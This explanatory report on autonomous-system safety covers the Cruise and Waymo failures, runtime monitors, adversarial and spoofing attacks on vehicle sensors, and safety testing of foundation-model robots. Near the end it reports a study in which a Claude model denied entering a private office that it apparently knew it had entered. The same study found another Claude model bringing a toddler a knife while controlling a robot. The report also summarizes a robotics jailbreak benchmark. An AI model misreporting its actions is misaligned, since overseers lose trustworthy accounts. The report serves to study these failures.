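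In remote assistance, a car sends a question with camera images to human staff elsewhere, a person answers, and the car continues driving itself. The staff usually do not steer, and they do not watch every car continuously, so they can help only after the software has detected a problem and requested help, or after an alert such as a collision report. Companies also employ field crews who collect stranded cars and operators who answer a telephone line for the emergency services.

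### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) gave California's regulators two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes, although much of the technical detail is blacked out.

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards a crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

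| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi, in the next lane, is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
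| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from where it first stopped |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed in its lane, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical and counts the danger in the next lane as a warning that the software missed. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

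The robotaxi's software detected its own collision but got the woman's position wrong. It located impacts using the tracked positions of nearby objects just beforehand. She was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It also failed to classify her as a person, but this made no difference at this stage because Cruise's collision response treated everything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

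A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software wrongly classified this one as a side collision. That triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. If either the collision classification or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

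Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so the car behaved as designed. It describes Cruise's system for predicting other road users' movements as a deep-learning model but does not attribute the mistaken collision report to a neural network.

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a simple measurement of wheel rotation. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classed the car as degraded and stopped it. This check worked even though the software was not tracking anyone under the car. Without it, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

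Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have had to get their approval before moving, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been struck. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

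### The remedy and the consequences for Cruise

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the fleet's overall safety record did not justify grounding it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Their decision left the same collision response running in every car.

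In November, Cruise recalled the software. NHTSA (2023) lists 950 affected units and describes the defect as a collision-detection subsystem that may make the car pull over after a crash. Cruise said that with its update the car would have stayed still on October 2, but that claim covers only one crash. A car hit on a railway crossing may need to move, so a remedy that favours staying still also needs to be tested in situations where the car should move.

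By then the California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company had paused driverless service everywhere. The department complained, among other things, that Cruise had not told it about the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise's staff played the full video, or tried to, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and in most of the meetings the staff did not mention it. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

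### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

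Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution. In CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), a California Public Utilities Commission hearing transcript, the company's lawyer said that the design had a "bias" towards asking and had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline in a later filing. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back to depots.

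The service could cope for hours and then fail quickly because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were available and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, waits would stay short. If demand rose about 15%, to 150 a minute, the backlog would grow by ten every minute. After half an hour, a new request would have 300 others ahead of it and would wait more than two minutes.

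Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the figure in Waymo's filing counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo attributes some of the stops to heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, at most 63, someone had to collect the car, which agrees with SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals.

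Most of the stops were therefore temporary, but SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline, so the overload that stranded the cars also made it harder to get them moved.

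Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, notes that images from that day also show some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car independently.

Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as saying the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence largely supports this view, although the rule that made cars wait for a response was a design choice. The rule suited a small fleet, in which few cars would send requests at once, and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew.

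Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for confirmation less often. The company told the supervisors that it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. It declined to tell them the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity.

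The change to the cars reduces the demand on staff and is probably more dependable than hiring more people for a rare peak. It also removes some human checks at junctions without working traffic lights. It is unclear how much safety those checks provided, because Waymo has not published how often its staff told a car to wait when the software would have gone.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

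Cruise's software detected a collision and Waymo's cars recognised dark traffic signals, so a missing alarm did not cause either failure. Other failures begin when a network receives an input unlike its training data and gives a confident answer anyway. Engineers try to catch these with an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how far each input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

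The threshold determines how often the detector raises false alarms. If it checks ten images a second and 1% of ordinary images score above the threshold, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the threshold is raised so that only one ordinary image in 100,000 exceeds it, false alarms will average nearly three hours apart, but the detector will miss more unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image may also be harmless, such as a new advertisement on a bus, and a road that looks ordinary may be covered in ice.

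A statistical runtime monitor can look for the effects of the ice instead, by checking whether the vehicle still moves as its safety argument assumes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a barrier function B that a network has learned. For a system with random disturbances, B must satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x

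B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state

the expected value of B at the next step ≤ B(x)

If all three conditions hold, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. If B(x₀) = 0.02, for example, that probability is at least 98%. The third condition may fail in use, because the vehicle or its surroundings differ from those in training.

The monitor works like a gambler who bets at every step that B will rise. The gambler's money M starts at 1 and changes as follows:

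M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λ × change in B)

The stake λ depends only on past events and is capped so that M never goes below zero. If the third condition holds, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches that level, which is 20 for α = 5%. The 5% limit applies to the whole episode, however often the monitor checks.

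With the simplest stake, λ = 1/B, M is the current value of B divided by its starting value. Every unsafe state has a B of at least 1. A system that starts at B = 0.02 triggers the alarm when B reaches 0.4, but one that starts at 0.1 triggers it only at 2, which may be too late. Cao and colleagues therefore raise the stake when B has been rising persistently and stop betting when it has been falling. In their experiments this improved detection from a wider range of starting states, though they do not claim that it always gives an earlier alarm. Connecting the monitor to a planned intervention on a learned robot policy reduced the number of unsafe runs. The calculation took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

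Earlier warnings lead to more false alarms. In one setting for episodes of 400 steps, the alarm level starts at about 7 instead of 20, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to nearly 14%. A slower setting starts the alarm level at about 1,090 and keeps the 5% limit, but may miss a fault that develops quickly.

Even a 5% chance of a false alarm per trip is high for a fleet. If 829 cars each made one trip under such a monitor, there could be about 41 false alarms, and each might stop a car or send a question to remote staff. Engineers could keep the chance of any false alarm across all 829 trips below 5% by dividing α by 829, but this would raise the alarm level from 20 to 16,580, so a real fault would take longer to detect.

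The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not the number of real failures the monitor misses. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the safety certificate has lost its statistical support, and that a system can move towards danger without triggering an alarm.

### Adapting after leaving the design domain

A system that detects it is outside its operational design domain still needs a way to respond. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) propose a controller that then changes its plans. They tested it in a simplified simulation of an autonomous ship sailing among crewed vessels.

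Before deployment, engineers divide the design domain into situations, such as "many large vessels, short time to collision". They use test data to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to another or to a failure. In service, the system updates these probabilities and calculates the chance of failure over the next 50 situations. If that chance exceeds a limit, the software finds the most dangerous situation, blocks any plan that continues through it, and recalculates. It repeats this until the chance is within the limit or it has blocked four situations.

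Vázquez and colleagues changed the probabilities in 20 variants, for instance to represent faster vessels. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in every variant, while the adaptive one met both limits in 14. But the limits were very loose. The chance of a near-collision only had to be below 95%, and the chance of having too little time to react below 99%. The result shows that the method can find a plan that meets a stated limit, but it is weak evidence about whether the ship would be safe. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary.

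In the case study, the way to avoid a critical situation was a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to halt the ship. Stopping may be right for a single vessel in open water, but a vehicle stopped on a city street can itself be a hazard, and an adaptive controller would need to account for that risk.

### Testing recovery as its own function

Ordinary driving rarely exercises recovery software. Quinn Emanuel notes that the October 2023 crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Those miles provided almost no evidence about what the car would do after hitting someone, so developers have to test that response separately.

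Some of those tests need to start from wrong information. If Cruise's software had received an accurate report of a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and passed the test. The dangerous case combined a wrong impact location with a wrong map. Testers can create such cases by moving the reported impact to another side of the car, deleting a tracked pedestrian or mislabelling a lane, first one at a time and then together.

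The decision to resume driving needs its own requirements. They should state what evidence or whose approval a car that has hit something needs before it moves again. They should also state what a car waiting at a junction does if it asks whether to proceed and gets no answer. It might ask again, treat the junction as a four-way stop, or turn off the road and park, and each option needs testing in traffic.

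Tests of one car at a time cannot reveal what happened in the blackout, because a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once. Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in a given minute. If the requests are independent, about eight cars will request help in an average minute, and more than 20 will do so in only about one minute in 7,000. A team that can handle 20 requests a minute would then almost always keep up. During a power cut, the requests are not independent, so this calculation no longer applies. A realistic test has to load the remote staff, hotline and field crews with requests from hundreds of cars at once, and include the congestion that the stopped cars cause.

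Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that, after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and cut the mobile network as well as the power, leaving the cars unable to contact remote staff for help. To test for that, a company would have to disconnect hundreds of simulated cars at once and count how many stop where they would block an ambulance.

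## Published tests with deliberate interference

Unlike power cuts and floods, an adversary looks for a controller's weaknesses. An adversary who can produce the input that causes a failure can exploit it, even if the failure is so rare that it barely affects an average such as Waymo's crash rate.

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network fail. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such inputs take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

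On a real road, the adversary also has to produce the input physically, and the resulting error has to get past the rest of the vehicle's software. Many attacks that work on a single network fail at one of these stages.

### Altered road signs

In the best-known test, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made graffiti-like alterations to a real stop sign, designed to fool a classifier from many distances and angles. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* reports that a road-sign classifier then identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

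The team had built this network and had full access to its weights. It received images already cropped to the sign, and no car acted on its output. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the result did not extend to detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to one detector.

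A study presented in 2025 at NDSS, a security conference, tested attacks on sign recognition in commercially available cars. According to UC Irvine (2025), it was the first large-scale evaluation of this kind on top-selling consumer brands, and it used the three most representative attack designs. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, but they did not carry over to other cars, and the overall success rate was much lower than laboratory results had suggested.

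One likely reason is that many commercial systems can keep a sign in memory after recognising it, even if the next frames do not show it. An alteration meant to hide the sign therefore has to work in almost every frame. Suppose it works in 84.8% of frames and the car records 20 frames on its approach. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 would be 0.848²⁰, or about 4%. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but it could still be far below 84.8%. The same memory could make a false sign more troublesome, because a single wrong reading might persist.

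Other parts of a driving system also tolerate brief errors. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", covers 121 papers on sensor attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that tracking software tolerates an occasional missed object, and that Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of other road users before predicting where they will go. In one study they describe, keeping a prediction wrong for six frames was much harder than making it wrong for one. A successful attack on one network is therefore weak evidence that a car would do something dangerous. But the commercial cars' resistance is not a dependable defence, since some attacks worked on some cars every time.

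### False signals to lidar, radar and satellite navigation

Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it registers as real. False lidar signals can cause a car to detect objects that aren't there, miss real ones or miscalculate its position.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues interfered with the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. Earlier tests had taken place in more controlled settings. The vehicle had a human driver and was on a closed private road. When they connected self-driving software to test the removal of objects, they kept the speed to 5 km/h. The 60 km/h result shows that false signals can reach a fast-moving sensor, but not how a self-driving car would behave at that speed. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports similar limits in its tests, which covered one family of lidars at low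 speed in clear, dry weather.

Self-driving cars often find their position by matching lidar data to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular algorithms for this on ground vehicles. False signals caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three, which exceeds the width of a typical lane.

To make a car brake hard, an attacker generally has to make a false object appear close to it, but a real object at that distance returns a dense pattern of lidar points that is difficult to imitate. Newer lidars also vary or mark their pulses to reject false returns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating false objects within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. They also describe a possible way round this limit, in which the false object appears farther away and the car's own prediction software predicts a collision with it.

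Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, should catch many of these errors. If false signals remove a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues consider fusion a significant obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, but only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review had been tested against it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a separate review of 48 studies, also found little work on fusion and limited real-world testing.

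Fusion offers much less protection when the false evidence agrees across sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false objects to camera and lidar data from 400 recorded scenes and deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of cases. They edited the recordings and did not send signals to real sensors, so the result does not show that anyone could produce such a match on a moving car.

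Fusion can also fail when only one sensor is affected, if the software depends heavily on that sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models on recorded data, disturbing either the camera or the radar. The table shows the changes in object-detection score for two models (CRN and RADIANT) and in distance error for another (Cam&mmWave).

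| Disturbance | CRN, detection score | RADIANT, detection score | Cam&mmWave, distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily blurred camera images | −25% | −25% | +412% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −8% | −4% | +13% |
| 70% of radar points missing | −3% | −3% | +3% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | −7% | −2% | +2% |

False radar data did little harm because these models take most of their information from the camera and discard radar points that do not match it. For the same reason, accurate radar data could not make up for a blurred image. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so an overall detection score may understate how much detection worsened straight ahead. They also used fixed forms of disturbance and did not search for the worst input, so a capable adversary might do more damage with either sensor.

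A false satellite position can drift from the true one so slowly that each reading looks plausible. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, look for a growing mismatch between the movement implied by satellite positions and the movement measured on board. On two of three sets of real vehicle data, their method had F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98, the best of the models they compared. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.95 would mean that one alarm in 20 was false and one attack sample in 20 went undetected. Attacks are much rarer on ordinary roads than in such data, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

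A successful attack on satellite navigation usually requires the attacker to know the vehicle's location, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). The paper also warns that fusion filters can miss a false track that is consistent with the vehicle's movements and the road network. It proposes comparing manoeuvres as well as positions. For example, if the satellite track implies a left turn but the camera shows the car going straight, one of them must be wrong.

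### Searching for disturbances that make a robot fall

The clearest comparison between random and deliberately chosen disturbances comes from walking robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested a simple walking policy for ANYmal in simulation. They pushed the robot in four standard ways, mostly with random forces, and it did not fall in 1,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the formula for failure-free miles gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such pushes would topple it.

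The team then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to choose the pushes. The adversary had the same force limit but could respond to the robot's movements, and it made the robot fall every time. This result is consistent with the 0.3% limit, which applies to pushes drawn at random, because the adversary found a sequence that random drawing would almost never produce.

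The results also depended on what the team rewarded the adversary for. When the team rewarded it for lowering the robot's own training score, the robot followed commands badly but stayed upright. The robot fell only when the team rewarded the adversary for causing falls. A search can therefore miss a dangerous failure because its designers rewarded the wrong outcome.

People were much less effective than the trained adversary. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an adversary limited to similar information and a similar reaction speed took 1.4 seconds.

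A harder test used the policy of Miki and colleagues, which had controlled a robot up a Swiss mountain and through the Subterranean Challenge without a fall. The adversary could alter the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading, the speed commands it received and, in simulation, the forces on its feet. Within the limits the team set, no single type of interference made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing them one at a time would have missed this weakness.

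The team repeated the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, using only false orientation estimates and commands. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the team stopped the test before the robot hit the ground. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright. Both results matched the simulation. The robot's ordinary estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so each error was realistic by itself and only the sequence was unusual.

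Shi and colleagues continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that a robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple either the simulated or the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The policy's accuracy in following commands barely changed.

However, retraining protects only against the weaknesses that a search has found. In an earlier experiment, the team retrained the simple policy against sideways pushes in one direction only. A new adversary that could push in both directions then toppled the robot by using the other direction. The team acknowledges that its method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. The team also did not attack the height map, which supplies 208 of the harder policy's inputs.

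There is less published evidence on robotic manipulation. Shi and colleagues cite one study in which training with objects that behaved adversarially made a grasping policy more robust. They also toppled a simulated robot whose controller used no learned policy and planned movements from a model of the robot, so this kind of weakness is not limited to neural networks.

### What a robustness certificate promises

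Adversarial training, which retrains a network against attacks, does not guarantee robustness. A robustness certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input (local robustness). Verifiers like those used on ACAS Xu can check this, but Brau and colleagues describe a method that requires only one run of the network.

Engineers build the network so that its output can never change by more than L times the change in its input. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. The gap between the top two scores closes fastest when one falls by as much as the other rises, which reduces the gap by √2 Lr. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

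r < (top score − second score) / (√2 L)

If L is 1 and the top two scores are 5.0 and 3.6, the certified distance is about 0.99. Training has to push the scores apart, or the certificates are valid but too small to be useful. Standard transformers have no finite L, because their attention layers can amplify a change without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no modified transformer with certificates as large as those of older image networks.

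The distance measure suits faint noise better than physical interference. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes between two images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.017 gives a distance of 0.94, which the certificate covers. Changing 5% of the values by 0.5, as a small mark on a sign might, gives a distance of about 6.2, which is too large for the certificate to cover. A person could still read the sign in both cases.

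An adversary has no reason to stay within the certified distance. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out that someone could cover a stop sign, and concludes that this kind of robustness supports no clear claim about the safety of an autonomous vehicle. A false lidar object is also a large change to the data. In addition, a car driving past a sign receives many different images, and each needs its own certificate.

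The mismatch is smaller when the input is a physical quantity. For example, engineers can compare a limit of 2 degrees on a robot's orientation error with measured errors. But the robot fell after a sequence of small errors, so a useful guarantee would have to cover the robot's movement over time as well as each output of the network.

### Disturbance limits of a PID loop

For a PID loop, engineers can often calculate such a guarantee. Take the drone from the stability-margin example, which corrects its heading with a gain of 2 per second, and suppose that gusts can turn it by at most 4 degrees per second. A steady gust at this limit pushes the heading off until the correction matches it:

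2 × error = 4, so error = 2 degrees

With a delay of only 0.1 seconds, this loop returns to its target without oscillating, so no timing of the gusts can produce a larger error. If the drone starts on its target heading, the 2-degree limit holds even when an adversary controls the wind, and no search for the worst gusts is needed to establish it. The limit assumes that the linear model is accurate and the motors can deliver the correction.

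The calculation also assumes that the sensor reading is correct. If a false signal shifts the compass reading by 10 degrees, the loop turns the drone until the reading matches the target, and the true heading ends up 10 degrees off. The stability margins do not change, and an integral term would not help because the measured error is zero. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which outside signals made drones' motion sensors register false movement. Such attacks require close range and precise alignment, and some flight controllers have several motion sensors that respond differently to interference.

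Disrupting a PID loop is therefore as easy as falsifying its sensor reading, but the consequences are easier to calculate than for a perception network. In this example, a false shift of 10 degrees causes a heading error of 10 degrees. A perception network's output may stay the same after a large change to an image but change completely after a small one.

### Interference with vehicles in service

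There are very few publicly confirmed cases of someone maliciously deceiving the sensors or networks of a self-driving vehicle in service. Researchers carried out all the attacks described above as experiments, and none of the accounts of the Waymo and Cruise failures mentions an attacker. Vehicle cybersecurity rules still require manufacturers to consider such threats.

Recorded attacks may be scarce because few people have the equipment, skill and motive to carry them out. Some attacks may also go unrecognised, since a slowly drifting satellite position can look like an ordinary navigation error. Waymo's 271 million miles of driving are weak evidence of how its cars would respond to a skilled attacker, because few of those miles, if any, involved one.

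## Robots run by foundation models

The aircraft, taxis and walking robots in the earlier cases each had one job. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, and a robot run by one can be given a new job with each spoken instruction. A conventional hazard analysis starts from a list of everything the system will do, but the developers of such a robot cannot write that list in advance.

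### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one large network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motion. Corsi and colleagues trace the idea to earlier robots in which a language model broke an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps, and separate routines carried out each step. A VLA produces the movements itself. Developers typically start with a network that has already learned from images and text how words relate to pictures, then train it further on demonstrations of robot tasks.

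Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics pairs a VLA with a second network. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the humanoid Apollo 2 putting a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf on request. The VLA moves the whole body as the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, steps to the shelves and puts it down. For longer jobs, which last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, the second network, an "embodied reasoning" model called Gemini Robotics ER 2, splits the request into steps for the VLA to carry out. It follows progress through the cameras and can retry a step that fails.

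One VLA can also control robots with different bodies. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a training method that learns from several kinds of robot data at once, and a smaller version of the 2026 model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. The safety evidence does not transfer as easily, because a heavier arm making the same movement hits with more force.

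### What a 96% success rate measures

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable. The company tested it with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. An ER model tracked the workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company did not disclose the number or length of the trials or the pace of the line.

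More trials give a more precise estimate of a robot's success rate. Succeeding in 24 of 25 attempts and in 960 of 1,000 both give a rate of 96%, but by the exact binomial method, the first result is consistent with a true rate from 80% to 99.9%, and the second with about 95% to 97%.

Even a precise success rate would leave the risk of injury open. Let a be the chance that a successful attempt hurts someone and b the chance that a failed one does. The chance of injury per attempt is then

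0.96a + 0.04b

The trial measured the two weights, but its published results include nothing about a or b. Most failures were probably harmless, such as dropping a bracket or putting one in the wrong slot. A success can also be dangerous if the arm swings close to a worker's face on its way to the right container.

A robot's success rate on one task is also a poor guide to its success rate on another. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's figures for the July model, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. It picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. The November model did better than its predecessor on more than 200 laboratory tasks, by 30% to 100% depending on the type of task, but a success rate measured on brackets still can't be assumed to hold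 for other tasks.

General-purpose models not built for robots can now also control them. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) report that in the past year Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, and OpenAI's Astra beat leading VLAs at handling objects. These results also measure skill, not the risk of injury.

### Physical limits below, judgement above

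The published safety design for Gemini Robotics is layered, with conventional controllers specific to each robot at the bottom. When it launched the first models in March 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) listed the classic safety measures as avoiding collisions, limiting contact forces and keeping a mobile robot stable, and said that its reasoning model could connect to such controllers. Engineers can specify and test these measures without knowing the robot's task, which is the main attraction of runtime assurance for any learned controller.

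Stability matters to the safety of a humanoid robot because the robot has no simple way to stop. An arm bolted to a bench can usually hold its position when a safety limit is triggered, but a humanoid that loses power in the middle of a step falls over, possibly onto the person it was stopping to protect. Its safe stop therefore has to be a controlled movement.

In the upper layer, the model assesses whether an action makes sense in its context. The vision-language-action (VLA) model released in September 2025 reasons before it acts and displays that reasoning, which Google DeepMind (2025) says makes the robot's behaviour more transparent. A person can then read the robot's explanation for an action, such as reaching for bleach, but the explanation doesn't prove that the action was safe.

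ER 2 detects people nearby, calls a safety routine to stop the robot if someone comes too close, and lets it continue once the way is clear. Parada calls such a stop a key requirement of the standards for robots that work beside people. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would therefore still need a conventional safeguard, such as a certified scanner that slows the robot when anything enters its area, and could treat the model's stop only as an extra.

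### The ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind tests the upper layer with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version. Its questions cover common-sense facts about physical safety, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. They test whether a model perceives a risk, reasons correctly about it and triggers an intervention.

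Some test items include written instructions that give a particular robot's limits, and the model is scored on how often its answers respect them. General knowledge isn't enough here, because whether a 15 kg box is too heavy depends on the robot's arm. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about such limits, which gave the best results so far on these items.

Two extensions followed in 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic, released with ER 2 in July, tests the reasoning model as a supervisor. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests for another program to act), predicts when a task is impossible, and asks for human help when unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, contains several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, across dozens of types of situation. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, while ER 2 resisted 82%.

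Failures fell from 18 in 100 to one in 200, which is a large improvement. But as 凤凰网 points out, the 99.5% figure is for Argon, not the VLA released the same day. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports it next to the factory result, so a reader could easily think both figures describe one robot. An average over a fixed list of prompts is also a weak guide to deliberate attack, since at that rate two prompts in a list of 400 would still work on Argon.

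### Safe answers and unsafe actions

A model can give safe answers in writing and still act unsafely when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

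Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the same models did well on written questions, which weakens any safety argument that relies on them. ASIMOV's use of images and video should narrow the gap, but answering a question about a scene still doesn't require a model to find the knife, keep track of who asked for it and notice who is standing at the end of the counter.

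The same experiments suggest that a robot's own account of its actions may be unreliable. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although the researchers judged that it knew or suspected it had. Accident investigators would therefore need a separate sensor record.

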